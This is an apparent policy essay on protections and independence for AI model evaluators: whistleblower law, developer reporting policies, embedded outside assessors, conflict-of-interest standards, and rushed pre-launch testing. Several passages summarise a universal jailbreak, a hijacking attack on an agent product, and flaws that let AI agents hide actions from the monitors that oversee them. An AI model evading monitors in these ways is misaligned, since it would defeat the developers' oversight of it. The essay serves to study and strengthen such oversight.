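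The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, but enforcing that protection can take years. Trevor Murray, a research analyst at the bank UBS, had to certify under the SEC's Regulation AC that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to make his research more favorable, and UBS dismissed him in 2012. He sued, and a jury sided with him. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that he did not have to prove that UBS meant to retaliate, but in 2025, 13 years after his dismissal, an appeals court threw out the verdict because of an error in the jury instructions.

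The National Labor Relations Act lets most private-sector employees discuss their pay and working conditions with one another, whether or not they have a union. An evaluator could therefore tell colleagues that her team had two days to run tests that needed two weeks. The act does not protect supervisors, so the leader of her team could not rely on it. It also gives little protection to employees who speak up out of concern for the public. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board ruled against nurses who had called a state hotline about the heat in a nursing home, because it found that they were worried about the patients and not about their own working conditions.

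#### The pending federal bill

Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, weaknesses that might let foreign entities steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger. The last category matters most to evaluators because it would cover some dangers that break no law.

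The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in support of the bill to the chairman of the Senate's health and labor committee, which has jurisdiction over it. In late September 2026, the bill's lead sponsor, Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January.

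Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that in June 2026 two members of the House released a draft proposal combining whistleblower protections with a three-year ban on state laws governing model development. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so evaluators could end up with weaker protection if Congress adopted the ban and wrote its own whistleblower rules narrowly.

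Reporting concerns to Congress also carries risks. EIN Presswire's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026) reproduces a letter in which Grassley relays an allegation that Meta fired two anonymous whistleblowers after they cooperated with his committee. Their complaints concerned child safety, not model evaluations, and Grassley invites Meta to dispute the allegation.

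### European law

The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2, 2026. The directive protects contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. People can also report directly to the authorities, and the EU's AI Office runs an anonymous channel for such reports.

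The directive may protect evaluators who report badly run tests, even though it covers only breaches of law. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document state-of-the-art evaluations, so a badly run evaluation may itself be a breach. The colleague in the 40-task test could argue that leaving out 23 tasks violated this duty, without having to show that the model was likely to kill anyone.

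The directive overrides confidentiality agreements when the reporter has reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach. It protects people who go public only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public or a failure by the authorities to act in time. The protection is less certain for someone who works in San Francisco. The AI Office can read her report, but it probably can't make her employer reinstate her if she is fired.

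British law goes further in one respect by protecting workers who reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and reveals a danger to someone's health or safety, even if no one has broken the law. This matters for Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London.

### Disclosures that remain unprotected

The table shows the position of an in-house evaluator in California.

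| What she discloses | To whom | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| A model poses a catastrophic risk | State attorney general, a federal agency or her manager | SB 53 |
| The developer broke the safety framework it published under SB 53 | The same | SB 53 |
| The developer misled investors about a test | SEC | Rule 21F-17 and federal bans on retaliation |
| Her team had too little time to do its work | Colleagues | Labor law, unless she is a supervisor |
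| A lawful practice makes the tests less reliable | A private evaluator such as METR | None |
| The score of an unreleased model | A journalist | None in most cases |

The gap in protection for staff who take concerns to private evaluators is a problem because those evaluators are often the people best able to judge the concern. Suppose a developer decides to count only one attempt per task in all its cyberattack tests. This is legal, it breaks no published promise, and the danger may be too indirect to count as "specific and substantial". An employee who runs these tests and thinks the practice hides real capabilities might want to ask someone at METR whether she is right. Her employer could dismiss her for revealing the practice, and SB 53 would probably not protect her.

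An evaluator could take her question to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office that tests AI models, since California's SB 53 protects reports to federal authorities. But the protection applies only if she has reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic danger or a violation. Evaluators who are still unsure therefore have the least protection, at the stage when talking to an expert could help them most.

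### One report at Anthropic

In February 2026, Anthropic gave its staff a revised policy on reporting breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and it published the revised policy in March. According to the company's update log, the revision expanded the reporting channels and added a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations.

Suppose the 40-task test was run at Anthropic and the draft Risk Report gives the score as 17. The scaling policy requires a Risk Report to document evaluations and their results, so the colleague who ran the attempts has reason to think that leaving out 23 would violate the policy. Her case would be weaker if the omission were only in a system card, because the policy's detailed rules on contents apply to Risk Reports.

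She could begin with an informal inquiry and ask whether the report should include both scores. This is easy, and the drafters might add the missing number that afternoon, but it may leave no record. Under its scaling policy, Anthropic commits to investigating reports, documenting its findings and updating the board, but the policy does not mention informal inquiries. If the drafters persuade her to drop the matter, the board may never hear about it.

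A formal report can be anonymous or signed. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, reviewed an earlier version of Anthropic's reporting policy and found that Anthropic used software from the company NAVEX for anonymous reports. The software can hide the reporter's name, but the contents of the report may identify her. If only two people knew about the 23, the evaluator will easily guess who reported it.

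The colleague can choose who receives her report from options that include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, document its findings and protect her from retaliation. The scaling policy does not specify who investigates. A member of the evaluator's own team would understand the scores best but be a poor choice of investigator.

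Anthropic's board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate. Otherwise, the company could keep a complaint from its directors by rejecting it. But a quarter is a long time when developers release a major model about every 110 days. If an evaluator reports an omission just after one update, the directors might not hear about it for three months, and the model could be on sale by then. Anthropic promises to notify them promptly only if it has confirmed a breach and found a material safety risk.

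If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one board member must receive it. This rule was already in the version of Anthropic's scaling policy that took effect on February 24. However, it does not explicitly prevent the officer from also receiving the report or helping to choose the investigator. The policy also has no equivalent rule for the chief executive, who decides jointly with the officer whether a risk assessment is adequate, so a complaint that they approved weak evidence would concern both of them.

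The two documents also differ in scope. The scaling policy commits Anthropic to a reporting process for "Anthropic staff", while AIWI found that the reporting policy seemed to let research partners and evaluation organizations use the channel too. AIWI also points out that the reporting policy is not a complete whistleblowing policy, because Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published.

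Anthropic has revised the scaling policy four times since February. None of the revisions changed the policy's text on reporting, but two affect how well reporting works. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside review, but Anthropic promises updates on noncompliance only to the board, so the Trust could lack the information that would lead it to demand one. The July revision also changed who reads the full Risk Report, which may leave fewer people able to notice an omission.

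SB 53 fills one gap in Anthropic's scaling policy, which does not promise updates to the person who reported. If a covered employee's report alleges a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53, Anthropic must update her every month.

### OpenAI's policy and the others

OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit terms. The policy is broader than Anthropic's published policy because it covers legal violations and breaches of company policy as well as safety concerns. Staff can raise concerns with a manager, the legal team or human resources, or through an anonymous hotline. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI directs employees to the same policy if they suspect a breach of the framework, and promises to investigate suspected breaches and correct those it confirms.

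Anthropic's text is more useful on the hardest question, how to handle a report about the person in charge of safety. It also commits Anthropic to telling the board about reports the company has rejected, while OpenAI's framework has no such commitment. But an OpenAI evaluator doesn't have to decide whether her concern is technically a breach of the safety policy before choosing a reporting channel.

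The other developers publish less. Microsoft's 2025 safety framework lets employees raise concerns about it through the company's existing channels, anonymously if they wish, and with protection from retaliation. xAI's framework from the same year mentions protections for staff who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, but a gradual weakening of the company's tests would probably not qualify.

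### Evidence on internal hotlines

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) studied nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies, made through hotlines run by NAVEX, whose software Anthropic uses. A one-standard-deviation increase in staff use of a company's system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlement costs over the following three years.

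This suggests that a busy hotline is usually a good sign, but it does not prove that hotlines prevent harm. Well-run companies may get more reports because their staff trust them, and they may face fewer lawsuits for reasons unrelated to the hotline. The study also looked only at lawsuits and settlements, not at whether the companies' technical claims were accurate.

The finding is hard to apply to an evaluation team because a small team files so few reports. NAVEX's clients typically receive about 1.6 reports a year for every 100 employees. At that rate, a team of 30 evaluators would file one roughly every two years, so the board could infer almost nothing from a year without reports.

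Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees brought 17% of the cases to light, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. This supports the claim that insiders see things that official watchdogs miss, although most of the cases came from other sources. Insiders also have reason to hesitate, since in 82% of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them into quitting or significantly changed their job.

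The evidence favors giving evaluators a good internal channel for reporting concerns, but it gives little reason to rely on that channel alone. An internal report works when someone with authority wants to fix the problem. If the chief executive wants to launch the model anyway, the evaluator needs to be able to take her concern to an outside lawyer or regulator, and to know that her manager will not see those messages through a monitoring system.

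### Trade secrets and hazardous details

The main objection to broad protection is that it would shelter people who leak valuable or dangerous information. A transcript from a cyberattack test could teach criminals how to attack a real network, and a virology evaluation could help someone build a weapon. Even a score can show competitors how far a developer has progressed. Developers could also find it harder to dismiss a careless employee who had recently filed a weak report.

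The objection is much stronger against public disclosure than against confidential reports to the government, since nobody can take back a dangerous detail once it is online. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, employees are not liable for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if they do it solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. California's SB 53 exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law. It also requires the attorney general to strongly consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing a report to other agencies.

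Evaluators can usually explain a problem without revealing dangerous details. The colleague in the 40-task test would need to disclose that the model solved 23 tasks with five attempts, that the threshold was 20, and that the published report gave only 17, but not the attack code itself. If investigators wanted to check her claim, the developer could show them the logs on its own premises.

Sharing concerns with private experts is the difficult middle case. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said he had removed anything sensitive from a document on preparing for advanced AI, then shared it with three outside researchers for feedback. He had also warned the board about weak security, but OpenAI said it did not dismiss him for that. Whoever was right, an evaluator could reasonably conclude that she might lose her job for asking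 an outsider for a second opinion.

A developer could solve much of this problem by naming two or three outside organizations in its employment contracts and letting evaluators consult them in confidence. The organizations would sign confidentiality agreements and agree on how to store hazardous material. This would meet part of the request in the "Right to Warn" letter without letting staff publish whatever they liked. The organizations would need enough access to check an evaluator's claims, and enough independence from the developer to say so if she was right.

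## The case for evaluators from outside the company

All the rules described so far apply to the developer's employees, and none removes the developer's own interest in a reassuring result. A fifth group therefore wants people from outside the company to run some of the tests, or at least to check how its staff ran them.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 illustrates the case for outside evaluators. The Transformer newsletter article *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI tested the model's safeguards and, after six hours of expert work, found a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses safeguards for many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testing campaigns had confirmed this. But UK AISI could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account.

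The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, says outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but do not replace it. It says outsiders can confirm the company's results, test the model with their own methods, and lend expertise the company lacks.

A developer can hire a fully independent outsider and still influence the result through the job it gives her. In the 40-task cyberattack test, if she was asked to rerun the documented procedure, with one attempt per task, she would get a score near 17 and confirm the original result. If she could choose her own method, she might allow five attempts per task and report about 23. If she was hired to assist the in-house evaluator, she would use whatever method the evaluator gave her.

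### The first embedded evaluators

Most outside evaluators have worked remotely, sending prompts to a model over the internet. This way they can learn what the model does, but not much about what the company's staff do. Charnock and colleagues compare embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer, to government inspectors who work on site at American slaughterhouses, nuclear plants and banks.

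METR tried this first, in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so changing one setting could hide an agent from it.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar pilot between July 21 and August 11. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. Both researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so.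 OpenAI said it had patched the flaws in its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

The two organizations also investigated the Hugging Face attack. Reuters reports that their researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, instead of the planned two days, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the organizations' report. The organizations also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed.

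METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But to their credit, they acknowledged that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry shaped their drafting, editing and redactions. Evaluators can feel that pressure without owning shares in OpenAI, so a ban on shareholdings would not relieve it.

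### Anthropic's contract with Accenture

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host embedded evaluators. On September 18, Anthropic named its first, the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will be the evaluator. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly, although it said the money should come from a pool or from government, neither of which is available yet.

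Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code. On the day of the announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published an open letter titled *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). One condition is that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer, which Accenture does not seem to meet.

Accenture has an advantage over a small non-profit because it has many other clients and would survive losing Anthropic. As a customer, it also has a reason to want Claude to be safe. But its programmers rely on Claude Code, so it has plenty of reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

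### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations. The table's descriptions of their tasks come from ITPro, and the ties and limits in the last column come from several sources discussed below.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Tie or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Cannot freely publish what staff tell it |
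| Goodfire | Training runs, by analyzing the model's internal workings | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; Anthropic invested in it in 2025 |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Also assesses Anthropic |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum |

Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information but may not object to a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

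The terms are much tighter on conversations with staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts it and is not on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI had promised "employee-like access", but few employees work under such restrictions. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

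Suppose the colleague who ran the 40-task test works at OpenAI and isn't on the list. If she writes to Apollo about the missing 23, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing it, which could easily reveal who she is. Apollo also can't publish what she says unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say so if OpenAI refuses to attest.

The attestation rule is defensible, because employees can misremember and a public report would spread the mistake. The pre-approved list is harder to justify. A developer can find out what outsiders have learned by reading their draft, and it does not need to know which employee spoke to them.

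### Who controls publication

Amodei said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". According to Reuters' unnamed sources, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as of October 5, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8.

Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports. The approval requirement therefore applies to the firms with the most to gain from pleasing Anthropic, and they would earn editorial freedom by first writing reports that Anthropic approves.

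OpenAI said it was redacting only confidential information, not seeking approval over whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. But trade secrets can also be evidence of danger. In the 40-task test, the score of 23 is confidential until the company that ran the test publishes it. A developer could remove that score from an outsider's report in good faith, and readers would still see only the reassuring score of 17.

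Charnock and colleagues would give developers only a narrow right to redact, and have evaluators state whether a redaction matters to their conclusions. The AI Evaluator Forum would limit how long redaction can take and allow it only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. The time limit would stop a developer from holding up a report indefinitely, and readers would at least learn from the evaluators' statement if something important was missing.

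### Observers and exclusive contracts

The companies' fear of leaks has led to two other proposals, according to Reuters. Under one, developers' staff would watch embedded teams work. Under the other, an evaluator embedded at one developer could not work at another at the same time.

It is reasonable to fear that an evaluator who studies OpenAI's training methods one day and Anthropic's the next might carry an idea across without meaning to. A company observer does little harm while an evaluator reads code, but could ruin an interview, since an engineer is unlikely to describe a skipped test in front of the observer. Charnock and colleagues warn that the evaluator's presence alone may lead some staff to censor themselves. A developer could have its staff supervise devices and documents but keep them out of interviews, which would fit the AI Evaluator Forum's demand for candid one-on-one conversations.

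Exclusive contracts would do more damage. METR has worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic this year, and there are few organizations like it. An evaluator with a single client would also depend on that client for all of its access and perhaps much of its income. Restricting individuals would make more sense. METR could send different people to each developer and have them wait some months before switching, though even this would be hard for a very small organization.

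### Anthropic's conflict test

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains the most detailed published test that a developer applies to outsiders. Anthropic uses it to choose reviewers for its Risk Reports. Besides expertise, the test has four parts:

1. The reviewing organization may not have a financial interest in Anthropic.
2. Neither the people who conduct the review nor anyone above them in the organization's reporting chain may have one.
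3. The same people may not have a close personal relationship with anyone at Anthropic, meaning a family tie, a romance or a shared home.
4. Reviewers should have reasons to be candid. A team should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies continuing to work with it.

The reporting-chain rule is a good one because a junior reviewer without shares might still soften a finding if her director owned $1 million worth. But the rule covers only people inside the organization, so it does not apply to a donor who holds the same shares.

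The test also has no specific rule on recent employment or job offers. Its specific bans are a minimum, and it includes a general requirement that reviewers have no conflicts of interest, so Anthropic could reject someone negotiating for a job there or decide that this was not a conflict. Since the share offering, Anthropic also needs to decide whether owning a little of its stock through a broad index fund counts as a financial interest. US ethics rules for federal officials generally exempt diversified funds, and a sensible test would do the same.

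Anthropic has to commission a full review if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions. Otherwise, a full review is required only if the Trust asks for one. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days, so executives may already have approved a launch when the comments appear. Apart from confidential information, reviewers can publish whatever they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

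The policy's section on external review does not mention embedded evaluators. It is therefore unclear whether Accenture has to pass this test at all.

### The AEF-1 standard and its critic

Evaluators have also written a standard for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* in December 2025. Transluce says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the Forum. The standard's first-named author, Conrad Stosz, is Transluce's head of governance and the Forum's chair, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, adopted the standard early.

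Section 2.2 of AEF-1 requires that the "system provider", the company whose system is under test, did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". Its checklist covers particular kinds of conflict, including whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors" (item 5). AEF-1 therefore relies largely on disclosure to address conflicts, even for shareholdings that would disqualify a credit analyst under Rule 17g-5.

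The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman is the most thorough critic of the AEF-1 standard. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he argued in November that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, that the charities fund the evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The only reply he reports came from people involved in the Forum, who pointed him to AEF-1. That persuaded him to write a second post in December, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), in which he searched the standard for loopholes.

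Bak-Coleman's strongest objection is about employment. The word "simultaneously" in the checklist question leaves out anyone who left the developer last month or will join it next month. When METR assessed Anthropic before its share offering, one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job, yet METR could still accurately answer "No", and did. However, Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, so the general duty to disclose conflicts worked in that case. It apparently failed in another case he found, in which a former OpenAI employee worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI and the report's checklist did not mention his recent job. The journal PNAS asks its authors about the previous 48 months, and AEF-1 could easily do the same.

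For family members, AEF-1 refers to direct equity held by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator whose sister runs the developer and owns shares he gave her, and says no specific question on the checklist would catch this. The general duty in section 2.4 should catch it, because any reader would want to know about it. But a checklist is meant to catch what people would rather not think of on their own, and Anthropic's test would rule this evaluator out immediately.

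Bak-Coleman also notes that section 2.2 bars control only by the company under test, so OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic. That evaluator would have a reason to exaggerate danger. Goodfire comes closest to a real example, since Anthropic invested in it in April 2025 and it now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman says there is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

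| Situation | Anthropic's reviewer test | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator owns shares in the developer | Barred | Disclosure |
| Her sister works there | Barred | No specific question |
| She left the developer last month | Not mentioned | No specific question |
| The developer has offered her a job | Not mentioned | No specific question |
| A rival developer owns part of her organization | Not mentioned | Disclosure |
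| Her organization's main donor owns shares in the developer | Not mentioned | No specific question |

His other two objections are harder to answer with a better checklist. One is that an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. METR and Redwood's account of the OpenAI investigation supports him, although they were worried about developers in general and not just their own next visit. Disclosing this conflict would be nearly useless because every outside evaluator has it. In its September letter, the Forum proposes a better remedy, which is to protect evaluators from retaliation and continue their funding after an unflattering report.

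The last objection is that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A donor with $1 billion of Anthropic stock would lose $50 million if bad news cut the price by 5%. She probably never sees a draft, so her influence is weaker than an employer's, but an organization that relies on her may hesitate to upset her. Under its own policy, METR asks whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust" in an assessment after reading the full details of its staff's conflicts. It would be fair to ask the same question about donors. Bak-Coleman goes too far if he means that past ties to industry or its charities disqualify an organization, because few people have learned to test frontier models anywhere else.

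### Who should pay

An evaluator paid by a developer risks losing that income. For rating agencies, the 10% limit on revenue from a rated client reduces this risk. An AI evaluator that earned equal amounts from six frontier developers would get nearly 17% of its income from each. It would need eleven equal clients to stay below the limit, and METR's comparison of safety policies covered only twelve developers. Evaluators that work solely for frontier developers therefore cannot meet the limit, although a firm as large as Accenture might.

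Charitable funding frees an evaluator from relying on the developer's fees but exposes it to the donors' interests. A pooled fund would work better. Suppose six developers each pay $20 million a year into a fund, and a board that none of them controls assigns evaluators to each company. A developer that receives a damning report pays the same amount the next year and cannot choose a friendlier evaluator, though it can still leave if the fund is voluntary. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* cites Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which began with steam boilers, as a model, and urges governments and companies to act before the first disaster.

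Government evaluators need no fee and have found real faults. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The center combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI, and the resulting attack succeeded about half the time. However, OpenAI's agreements with the US and UK governments are voluntary. Governments also have interests of their own, such as staying ahead of rival countries.

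None of these arrangements guarantees access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats independence as depending on who controls the computing power, data, funding and model access, and considers whether evaluators can publish, repeat and continue their work. An evaluator with a guaranteed budget still needs the developer to give her access to the model, but the budget would make it easier for her to complain publicly if the developer refuses.

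### State audit laws

Illinois has gone furthest. According to Charnock and colleagues, its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to commission a yearly outside audit of their compliance with one section of the law, which includes the duty to publish a safety framework. The developer still hires the auditor, who could presumably complete the audit without testing a model, since it concerns compliance. In the 40-task example, the auditor might confirm that the company had run a cyber evaluation as promised in its framework without asking how many attempts the company counted.

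California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI evaluators in September 2026. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that SB 813 sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state assembly member who backed both, pointed out that independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest. A registry shows the public who the evaluators are, but developers can still pay them. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether to require developers to accept embedded evaluators and whether to define an adequate audit.

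Weak laws on outside evaluation also carry a risk. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". After an accident, a developer could cite a clean audit in its defense, even if the auditor had never looked at the test relevant to the accident.

### What outsiders need from in-house evaluators

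Outside evaluators depend on the developer's own staff for most of their evidence. The Frontier Model Forum says that repeating a test may require a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, from the exact prompts to the scoring rubric. In-house evaluators write that documentation, and they also know things that nobody has written down. METR said that some of the weaknesses it found at Anthropic would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific technical knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

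Outside evaluation may even make written records scarcer. Charnock and colleagues note that documents may become subject to compelled legal disclosure once a developer shares them with outsiders. A cautious lawyer could therefore advise evaluators to write less, which would also leave internal auditors with fewer records to review.

Bringing in outsiders makes some staff rules more important. The most useful rule would require staff to keep records of every test attempt and give outsiders the same logs that staff can see. Someone other than the person who ran a test should prepare its records for the outsiders, and the developer should give a reason whenever it denies a request, as Charnock and colleagues recommend. Staff should also be free to speak to outside evaluators without a manager's approval.

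The developer can itself close the largest gap in AEF-1 by forbidding its staff to discuss jobs with an outside evaluator during an assessment and for some months afterwards. The developer would lose a few good recruits, but the ban would hurt evaluators more, since a developer may be the best-paying employer in their field. Some might avoid working as outside evaluators because of it. A ban of six months would be easier to accept than one of several years.

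Even with these rules, what the outsider learns depends on what she asks for. She will get 17 if she asks for the result of the cyberattack test, but she can count the 23 herself if she asks for all 200 attempts.

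## Whether bias enters through the evaluators or through the executives who decide

An outsider can count all 200 attempts in the 40-task cyberattack test only if the developer's staff had time to make them. Suppose each attempt takes six hours and the team can run ten at once, so the test takes five days. If executives have announced a launch and leave two days for testing, the team can make only 80 attempts, or two per task. The model might then solve 19 tasks, one short of the threshold. It would look safer than it is even if the evaluator owned no shares, reported every attempt and signed an honest attestation.

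Rules on evaluators' shares, trading and job moves are best suited to bias that comes from the evaluators' own interests, and don't address bias that comes from deadlines and decisions above them. Current and former staff, mostly at OpenAI, have publicly complained about deadlines several times. Complaints that an evaluator skewed a safety result are much harder to find, though this may be partly because deadlines are much easier to see.

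### Hurried tests at OpenAI

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that some members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush their tests for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Its sources were three people who withheld their names for fear of retaliation. The company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and the testers had to finish in one week.

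A representative of the preparedness team agreed the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough. His team had rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities in advance. A company spokesperson denied cutting corners and promised more time in future. The two sides disagree about whether the week was enough. Nobody in the article accuses an evaluator of changing a score, and staff expected the model to pass anyway.

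The preparedness team warned the Safety Advisory Group that the deadline would also limit the group's time to analyze the results. Internal auditors would have had the same problem if they had needed to finish before the launch.

OpenAI took one good precaution in April, when the representative and the company's leaders agreed to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested if the new tests revealed anything alarming. Having a substitute gave executives less to lose by accepting a bad result. But the plan could help only if one week of testing was long enough to find the problem.

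In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test its models. The report relied on eight people, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and that a current tester called this "reckless". A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing. If that is right, a test lasting a few days could easily have missed them.

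OpenAI told the newspaper that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. This is plausible, since software can do in hours what used to take people weeks, but automation helps less when staff have to invent new ways to bring out a dangerous ability. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated *Preparedness Framework*. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised", and staff who don't know what the company promised can't object when it breaks a promise because of a deadline.

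Communications and lobbying staff, as well as executives, may influence what an evaluation team reports. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused OpenAI's exit terms, told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what it considered appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

Complaints about speed continued in autumn 2026, when David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches, resigned. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he wrote that the company was sprinting between launches without the care he thought necessary. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The blogger thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes Robinson at length,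 and in those passages he blames OpenAI's culture and accuses no evaluator of skewing a result. He is a good witness on this point because overseeing the safety reports gave him a better chance than most of noticing a score that didn't fit.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that some Anthropic staff with direct knowledge of the models fear executives will choose profits over safety. Anthropic replied that it may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow more security work. The staff were predicting what executives would do, so their fear is not evidence that anyone has overridden a test.

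### Results that stopped or delayed a launch

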